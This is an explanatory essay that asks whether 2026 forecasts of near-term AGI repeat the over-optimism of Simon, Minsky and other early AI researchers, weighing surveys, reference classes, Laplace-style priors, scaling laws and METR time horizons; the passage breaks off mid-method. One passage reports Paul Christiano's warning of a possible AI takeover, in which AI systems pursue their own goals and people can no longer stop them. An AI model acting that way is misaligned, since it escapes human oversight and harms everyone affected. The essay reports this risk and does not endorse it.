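# Do today's short AGI timelines repeat the errors of 1960s AI optimism?

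## What was predicted in the 1960s and what is predicted now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Predictions of AGI are about as old as the field of artificial intelligence, which took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Within a few years, some attendees publicly and incorrectly predicted that machines would match human intelligence within about a generation.

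In late 2026 a number of forecasters again expect AGI soon, some within a year or two. Sceptics say they are repeating the mistake of AI's founders. The forecasters answer that, unlike the founders, they have measured trends, enough computing power, and systems that already do real work. A "short timeline" usually means a forecast that AGI, or AI able to automate AI research, will arrive within about ten years. Comparing the two generations' predictions takes care, because popular accounts often garble the early ones and current forecasters give dates for several different events.

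### The founders' predictions

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, tracked down the original sources of many early predictions to read them in context. He puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He thinks later writers commonly exaggerate what the best-known predictions of the period implied.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who wrote some of the first AI programs, made some of the most famous early predictions about AI. In a 1957 talk he said that the world already had machines that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He set no date for that, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having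 considerable aesthetic value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The chess prediction was a bigger claim in 1957 than it would be now, because several early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought.

The second prediction dates from 1960, when Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People who quote this sentence usually leave out the argument about jobs that surrounds it. Simon expected work to be divided by comparative advantage, with machines taking the tasks where their advantage over people was relatively greatest and people keeping the rest. He thought people would keep work in rough physical surroundings (such as driving earth-moving equipment), some kinds of problem solving that nobody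 had reduced to a routine, and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

Muehlhauser takes this passage as a reason to doubt that Simon meant anything like AGI. That seems a little generous to Simon. He begins the disputed sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically", and comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even if machines are better at every task. So the technical claim should be read more or less as he worded it, with a deadline of 1980, and it failed. The context does show that he wasn't predicting the end of human work.

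Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, was vaguer about dates. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", adding that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, but the word "may" makes the prediction hard to count as simply wrong. In 1967 he dropped the hedge and said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s.

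The most extravagant quotation of the period is probably not genuine. A 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, quotes Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print, and decades later he still called it made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, with the right equipment and some basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth. In fact, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky may still have said something similar, but the quotation is too unreliable to support an argument about what the founders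 believed.

### What the rest of the field thought

Simon and Minsky were prominent, but the earliest known survey of opinion suggests that many in the field expected slower progress. In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. The survey, conducted in 1972, asked them when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The first group therefore expected such machines by 1992, which is roughly Minsky's schedule, while the largest group did not expect them before 2022.

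The 1972 survey is imperfect evidence about the 1960s because it was taken after the field had already had some setbacks. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Some of the people who chose "more than 50 years" in the survey might have been more optimistic in 1960.

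Some experts already had doubts in the early 1960s. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, told a panel in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought on computers had met with "but qualified success". He suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider himself said the wait might be ten years or 500. It is hard to say how common such views were. As Muehlhauser points out, the vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of how fast the field would move, and the sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. Of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection he examined,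 only five come from AI scientists writing before 1971. The phrase "1960s AI optimism" therefore describes the views of a handful of eminent optimists and an unknown share of their colleagues.

### Symbolic AI and language models

The two generations had very different machines in mind. In 1963 Shannon divided the research of his day into three approaches. The logical approach looked for procedures guaranteed to solve every problem of a given class, the heuristic approach relied on rules of thumb, and the neurological approach simulated networks of nerve cells. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from the neurological approach in that time without a breakthrough in brain science. Today's systems descend from the neurological approach, while the optimism of the 1960s was mostly about the other two.

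The first two approaches together make up most of what people now call symbolic AI. A programmer chooses symbols to stand for the parts of a problem, such as the pieces on a chessboard or the formulas of a proof, and writes rules for turning one arrangement of symbols into another. The program then searches for a sequence of permitted steps from the starting position to the goal. The Logic Theorist, which Simon wrote with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw in the mid-1950s, proved theorems this way, working backwards from the formula it had to prove towards axioms and theorems already in its store. The number of possible sequences multiplies at every step. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means 30¹⁰ lines of play, about 590 trillion. Rules of thumb, or heuristics, reduce the search by discarding branches that look unpromising, but somebody has to think of them, and they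 tend to suit one kind of problem. A person also generally had to state explicitly whatever the program needed to know about chess, English or kitchens. Shannon had already pointed out in 1961 that a computer can imitate a process only if someone can describe that process exactly, and that nobody could do this for human thought.

Programmers give a language model almost no explicit descriptions of anything. The model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During training, a procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, so the error is about 1.39 if *p* was one quarter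 and about 0.69 if it was one half. After trillions of these comparisons, the network can continue text on most subjects people write about, though no programmer supplied rules for those subjects. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. This last kind of training teaches reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a developer also connects the model to tools and feeds the results back to it as new text, it can work through a long task as an "agent". For the comparison with the 1960s, it matters that one network handles many kinds of task and that engineers can usually improve it by adding data and computing power. It also matters that nobody wrote down the information the network uses, so people have to test it to find out what it can do.

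### The forecasts of 2026

The shortest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a runaway acceleration of AI research. The group's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A higher milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. TED-AI is the closest of the three to AGI, though its definition is rather more demanding than most definitions of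 AGI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. It also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, a research nonprofit, which estimated that AI progress at the developer Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Mother Jones noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in the report, and that OpenAI had found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar metric. A forecast that moves this far on evidence outsiders cannot inspect deserves some caution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the move towards shorter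 timelines is in the right direction, still puts SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR had appeared by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives a forecast for a more advanced kind of AI, superintelligence. He means systems much better than humans at almost everything. In a November interview, which thezvi covers in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gave "something like maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also told a lecture audience that, going by progress since 2018,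 in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

His most quoted sentence is about yet another event, an AI takeover. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the first of his lectures, in which he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. He declined to put a firm number on the risk because, he said, there is no quantitative model or reference class (a set of similar past cases) to base one on. People who cite the failures of the 1960s think they do have a relevant set of past cases, at least for predicting when AGI will arrive.

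These forecasts are outliers even within the AI safety community. Mother Jones reports that the consensus there puts the most extreme risks a few years away rather than a few months. Forecasts measured in years can still be short, though. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

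Alexander is also unusually explicit about the gaps between these events. He gives even odds that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields less than four years after AGI as he defines it. He also gives even odds that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after AGI. On his numbers, AGI could arrive in 2034 and people could still be doing most office work in 2040.

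Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, fall in the same range. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. TechBullion is not a careful source (the same article misdates the main result of a well-known survey by seven years), but Metaculus's own question list for July 2026 gives a similar date, October 2032, for the "first general AI system". The conditions include passing a long adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine in conversation, and assembling a model car, which has little to do with office work. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast for "weakly general AI", a lower bar, was August 2028.

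Expert panels give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert puts AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The report sets a high bar for AGI, which has to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist considers 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the experts' median date gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though medians taken across a panel do not strictly multiply.

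The experts also disagreed a great deal, which the medians don't show. In the first round of results from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The vast majority of forecasts still fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies were predicting.

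The largest survey dates from October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts and its partners questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the pooled answers gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts and its partners also asked when machines could fully automate every human occupation, and the pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but AI Impacts says the two questions "as always" got very different answers. The change of wording moved the 50% date by 69 years, far more than the gap between most of the named forecasters.

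Simon allowed twenty years for human-level AI and Minsky a generation, so neither had a short timeline by the ten-year standard. Simon's ten-year deadlines were for chess and music. Today's cautious forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the researchers in the 2023 survey, each allow around 24 years, about as long as Simon and Minsky did. The AI Futures Project allows a little over one year.

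| Forecast | Event | Date given | Years ahead | Short timeline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | by 1967 | 10 | No: a single skill |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | by 1980 | 20 | No |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass humans in general intelligence | "within our lifetime" | open | No |
| Minsky, 1967 | Few parts of intellect beyond machines | "within a generation" | about 25–30 | No |
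| 67 computer scientists, 1972 (published 1973) | Intelligence at the adult human level | 27% within 20 years; 32% in 20–50; 42% later | 20 to over 50 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | about 1 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | about 1 | Yes |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | about 1/3 within a year, if no slowdown | 1 | Yes |
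| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 | about 4 | Yes |
| Alexander, undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027; 50% by 2034; 75% by 2045 | about 8 (median) | Yes |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 (median) | about 6 | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | 24 and 21 | No |
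| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 10% by 2027; 50% by 2047 | 24 (median) | No |

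## What the argument from past failure claims, and what it can show

People who compare short timelines with the optimism of the 1960s often run two arguments together. The simpler one, the track-record argument, goes like this:

1. People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the forecasts that have come due were too early.
2. Today's short timelines are forecasts of the same kind.
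3. Forecasts of the same kind tend to go wrong in the same direction.
4. So today's short timelines are probably too early.

The shared-cause argument has the same conclusion but gets there differently:

1. The forecasts of the 1960s were too early because the forecasters made particular mistakes about intelligence and about how research progresses.
2. Today's forecasters are making the same mistakes.
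3. Those mistakes make AGI look closer than it is.
4. So today's short timelines are probably too early.

A person can make the track-record argument without knowing anything about AI, since it needs only a list of forecasts and dates. The shared-cause argument takes more work, because it requires finding out why the early forecasts failed and showing that the current ones have the same faults.

The track-record argument, in the general form Muehlhauser had encountered, is that AI has been over-hyped repeatedly, so today's projections are probably too optimistic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses a version of it too. In an October 2025 lecture quoted by the trade publication R&D World, he said he had heard for a quarter century that the field would solve its problems "next year with a little bit more data".

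Marcus relies more on shared causes in his own writing. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* includes a passage from the summer of 2025 in which he criticises timelines of two to three years. He lists things language models still did badly, such as following the rules of chess, counting letters, and coping with unfamiliar circumstances. He traces the last of these to a weakness of neural networks that he analysed in 1998, and says nobody has a principled solution to any of them. He also notes that self-driving cars could get around Menlo Park, California, a decade ago but have yet to drive through a winter in Buffalo. He thinks it is easy to imitate people roughly with a lot of data, but hard to get things to really work.

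His list describes the models of mid-2025, so anyone using it against a forecast from late 2026 would first have to repeat the checks on newer models. He is also closer to the forecasters than his tone suggests. He writes that even ten to twenty years would not be much time to prepare, and a forecast of ten years still counts as a short timeline.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the fullest version of the shared-cause argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She describes AI as alternating between "springs" of confident prediction and heavy investment and "winters" of disappointment and cuts. Her most recent example of a failed promise is the self-driving car, which several companies had announced for 2020. She blames the cycle partly on four fallacies that she finds in both early and recent work.

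One is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program counts as a step towards AGI. People said this about the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and the language model GPT-3. If there is no such continuum, a program can become superhuman at chess without bringing AGI any closer.

Another is the assumption that the tasks people find easy or hard are also easy or hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that the reverse is often true. Computers did well at checkers and intelligence tests long before they had the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Mitchell's explanation is that people are largely unaware of how complex their own thinking is. She quotes Simon as saying that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, roughly the time it takes to recognise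 your mother. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher in neural networks, said that AI could probably automate, either then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Both men took fast perception to be simple, though Simon was dismissing it as uninteresting and Ng was promising to automate it.

Mitchell borrows a third fallacy, the wishful mnemonic, from Drew McDermott. Researchers commit it when they name a program or a test after a human ability and then assume the name is accurate. The last fallacy is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. Simon and Allen Newell held that a system for manipulating symbols had everything it needed for general intelligence, without a body. Mitchell sees the same assumption in recent attempts to estimate how much computing power would match the brain. She cites research on "embodied cognition", which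 holds that human thought depends throughout on perception, action and emotion.

These fallacies explain why somebody might be overconfident, but a person can commit one and still be right about the date. Mitchell allows for this, calling it a matter of debate whether bigger networks and more data would be enough and offering no date of her own. She was writing in mid-2021, and some of her examples are out of date. She lists carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but language models now do this routinely. The continuum fallacy is mostly about programs like Deep Blue that do one thing, so it may not apply to a network that handles many kinds of task. Each cause of overconfidence she proposes therefore needs checking against current systems.

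### What the collected forecasts show

The track-record argument looks easier to check, because researchers have collected the forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. The experts' forecasts often differed by fifty years. Of their 62 forecasts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the forecast. Non-experts' forecasts were similar, with 13 of 33 (39%) in that range.

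Armstrong and Sotala then looked at the 15 forecasts that had already failed and found that they were spread out in much the same way as the rest. They concluded that recent forecasts might well suffer from the same biases as the failed ones. They recommended being much more uncertain about any AI timeline, which means giving more probability to dates both earlier and later than the forecaster's. They did not conclude that AI would come later than people were saying.

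AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a problem with the comparison between failed forecasts and the rest. A forecast can only have failed if its date has passed, so failed forecasts are disproportionately short ones. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2012, all the forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with the ten- and twenty-year forecasts from 1990 and the ten-year forecasts from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year forecasts, although only a third of all the forecasts were. So if failed forecasts look just like the full set, the later forecasters were probably doing something different from the earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

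A direct comparison gives their conclusion more support. AI Impacts found that forecasts from before and after 2000 were spread over similar distances into the future, though most of them were made within a couple of decades of each other. But the six from before 1980 all fell below the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time (½⁶). So the early public forecasters were unusually optimistic, even compared with later people who chose to make public forecasts.

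Always putting AI about twenty years away, whatever the year, isn't necessarily a mistake, though it looks like one. Someone who believes that AGI has a fixed 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always say there is an even chance of it within twenty years, because 0.966²⁰ is about one half. That person's forecasts are consistent, even though they learn nothing from a year without AGI.

The collection does support one correction in the sceptics' favour. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the overall difference was on the order of a decade. One plausible reason is that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field, as AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* notes. Another, from AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter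 predictions*, is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't hold. The expert panels therefore deserve some weight against the best-known individual forecasters. The size of the correction is very uncertain, though, and the surveys could be wrong too.

### One failure or many?

The collection is also a poor sample. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't really about general AI from the 95 forecasts, and added a few that were missing, which left 65. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from three sources: the five by early AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled the original list. One of those futurists had co-founded the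 institute, and it had created the website that published most of the interviews. People searching in other circles might have found quite different forecasts.

Even one person's record can depend on which statements a reader finds. Shannon sounded sceptical on the 1961 panel, but Mitchell quotes him saying that same year that he confidently expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years.

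The biggest gap in the collection is between 1971 and 1992, with only three individual forecasts of human-level AI. Two were by Moravec and one was by David Waltz, an AI scientist. All three extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. The gap matters because people often cite the AI boom of the 1980s as the second time the field promised human-level AI and failed. That boom was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Many hopes for expert systems failed, but they were mainly commercial hopes.

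Mitchell counts the 1980s as a full cycle, with some justification, since the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative did put a lot of money into general AI. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but leans towards seeing the boom as commercial. I think he is closer to the truth about timelines, because hardly anyone in that boom seems to have published a date for human-level AI.

The failures that do exist are also not independent of each other. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, and in 1970 he moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to around 1994, plus or minus ten years. Counting these as three failed forecasts would be a mistake, because they are one man's revisions of one opinion. Simon, Minsky and their colleagues knew each other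 and worked with similar methods, so their errors are closer to one large failure than to several small ones. The dates given in many later forecasts have not yet arrived. Among futurists who made forecasts before 2000, the median predicted date was 2031.

The track-record argument also depends on which past cases count as "the same kind". Past forecasts of AGI by AI scientists count against short timelines. Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build are a class more favourable to them. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, lists 11 examples of this class, with a median completion time of 75 years. Counting from 1956, that would put AGI in 2031, although the list is bound to favour completed projects. Davidson also considers technologies that transformed work and society, which are rare and so point to a lower chance of AGI. None of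 these classes is clearly the right one, and he calls all his arguments from them fairly weak.

### What seventy years without AGI are worth

As long as AGI doesn't exist, every forecast of it that has come due is a failure, however good the forecasters were. We therefore learn little from the record of failure beyond the fact that people have been trying since 1956 and haven't succeeded. We would learn more if the forecasters had given probabilities, because "a 10% chance by 1980" would not have failed in the way Simon's flat assertion did, but few of them gave any. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that long-range forecasts on other subjects also often lack probabilities and are too vague to check.

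Laplace's rule of succession turns a run of failures into a probability. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and assume that at the start every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After *n* failures, high values of *p* have become implausible, because they would probably have produced a success by now. Each value has a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and averaging over these weights gives the chance of *m* more failures in a row:

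(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AGI did not arrive in the 70 years between 1956 and 2026. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 71/81 chance, or about 88%, that it won't arrive in the next ten years either. That leaves about a 12% chance that it will, before considering any evidence about present systems.

Davidson did the same calculation from 2020 and got 20% by 2036. He thinks this is too high, because the rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. It implies that in 1956 there was a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, which is more optimistic than Simon. Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", which he bases on his reference classes and common sense. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, then in his preferred version the chance of success in the next year, after *n* failures, is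 1/(*N* + *n*). Applying that formula to 2026 gives:

| Chance of AGI in the first year of research | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central value) | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

If progress depends on the number of researchers or the amount of computing power, rather than on calendar years, a large share of the "trials" are recent or still to come, because both have grown quickly. Counting researcher-years raised Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%. After combining the methods and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he settled on about 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

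The table also shows that past failure only slightly changes the estimate of someone who always expected AGI to be difficult. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the annual chance by only about a fifth, to 1/370. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts that chance below about 5% must be relying mostly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

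On the other hand, these numbers mean that the forecasters need strong evidence. Laplace's 12% is odds of 10 to 71, so reaching even odds of AGI within ten years takes evidence about seven times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. The AI Futures Project's central forecast is even odds within roughly a year, which takes evidence about 71 times as likely, or about 370 times on Davidson's central value. Evidence about present systems could be that strong. Davidson deliberately leaves out all evidence about how close AGI is and how fast the field is approaching it, and he notes that some people consider this the most important evidence.

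### What an optimist's forecast is worth

Suppose the people forecasting AGI soon are incurable optimists. Bayes' rule shows how much their forecast should change anyone's mind:

odds of AGI soon, given the forecast = prior odds × P(forecast if AGI is near) / P(forecast if AGI is far)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If optimists predict AGI soon 95% of the time whether or not it is near, the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the odds stay at 10 to 71 and the probability stays at 12%. Their forecast is then no evidence that AGI is near, but it is also no evidence that AGI is far away. If optimists respond to the facts a little, and predict AGI soon 90% of the time when it is near and 60% of the time when it is far away, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to about 17%.

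The forecast would count against AGI being near only if optimists were less likely to make it when AGI is near than when it is far off. That could happen if researchers exaggerate most when the work is going badly. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, said in 1982 that when funding had been hard to get, the field had found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". But this argument depends on what causes the forecasts, so a sceptic would have to show that the same cause applies today, when money for AI is plentiful.

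A sceptic might also say that experts have repeatedly underestimated the difficulty of AGI, so there are probably more obstacles than anyone can see. This is a better argument than counting failures, but it too depends on whether the cause of the past errors, researchers' inability to see obstacles in advance, still applies.

The track record is therefore a good reason not to take a forecaster's word for it, and a reason to start from a fairly low probability. It can't show that the evidence behind a particular forecast is bad. Only the shared-cause argument can do that, so it has to carry most of the weight. The suspected causes of the early failure are:

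- Forecasters relied on their own judgement, with no measured trend to extrapolate and little feedback on their mistakes.
- Computers were far too weak.
- Programs worked in toy domains, task worlds so simplified that the methods did not work outside them.
- Success on tests and demonstrations did not carry over to useful work.
- Researchers described programs in words that credited them with more than they did.
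- There were obstacles that nobody had foreseen, such as the difficulty of perception and common sense.
- Some forecasters expected machines to speed up the research themselves.
- Optimistic forecasts brought their authors money and attention.

These causes may not have mattered equally, so counting how many have gone away won't settle the question. One serious cause that remains could be enough to make today's forecasts too early.

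## Forecasting by measured trend and forecasting by judgement

Simon and Minsky forecast by judgement. They had seen programs prove theorems and play board games, and they had opinions about how much of human thought worked the same way. But nobody had measured those programs on a common scale, so there was no trend to extend to 1980. Defenders of short timelines say they have such trends. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic of his sceptical views who argues that several measures of AI capability have grown exponentially in recent years, and that extending them "suggests very short timelines".

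The contrast is mostly fair, though Moravec and Waltz extended a measured trend in computing power between 1971 and 1992. That trend measured hardware rather than what AI programs could do. Today's forecasters have trends in AI performance, and the ones they use most are scaling laws, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a language model's prediction error, or loss, to the model's size and the amount of text in its training. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. Then they fitted this formula to the final losses:

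*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L* is the loss, the average of −log *p* over the text. *E* is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, which is above zero because even an ideal predictor can't always know the next word. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from its limited training data. *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β are constants chosen to best fit the measured losses.

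The exponents determine how much scaling up is needed for a given improvement. If α were 0.3, doubling the number of parameters would shrink the size term by 19%, and halving that term would take about ten times as many parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to make a testable prediction. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann's team calculated that Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, was about four times too big for the compute used to train it. They then used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

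Chinchilla also showed that an earlier fit had led to the wrong practical conclusion, even though it too was a smooth curve based on plenty of data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers whose computing power increased tenfold to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues advised multiplying both by about 3.2. Part of the disagreement came from a technical setting that the earlier team had kept the same for training runs of every length.

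The founders of AI had nothing this precise. But a scaling law doesn't give a date for any ability, because its formula doesn't include time. *N* and *D* grow only when someone pays for bigger training runs. The law also describes only how well a model predicts text, while developers now do a lot of further training on tasks with checkable answers.

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, the hardest part would be forecasting what a model can do, because a small improvement in prediction can make a large difference to its performance on a task. Suppose a model has to get all 100 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Over the same range, −log *p* on those steps falls from 0.05 to 0.001, which would hardly be visible in an average over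 all kinds of text, so somebody has to test the model on the task itself.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests models on tasks and expresses the result in units that are easier to understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, with a result that a computer can score. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.)

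An AI agent then attempts each task six times. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *s* measures how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

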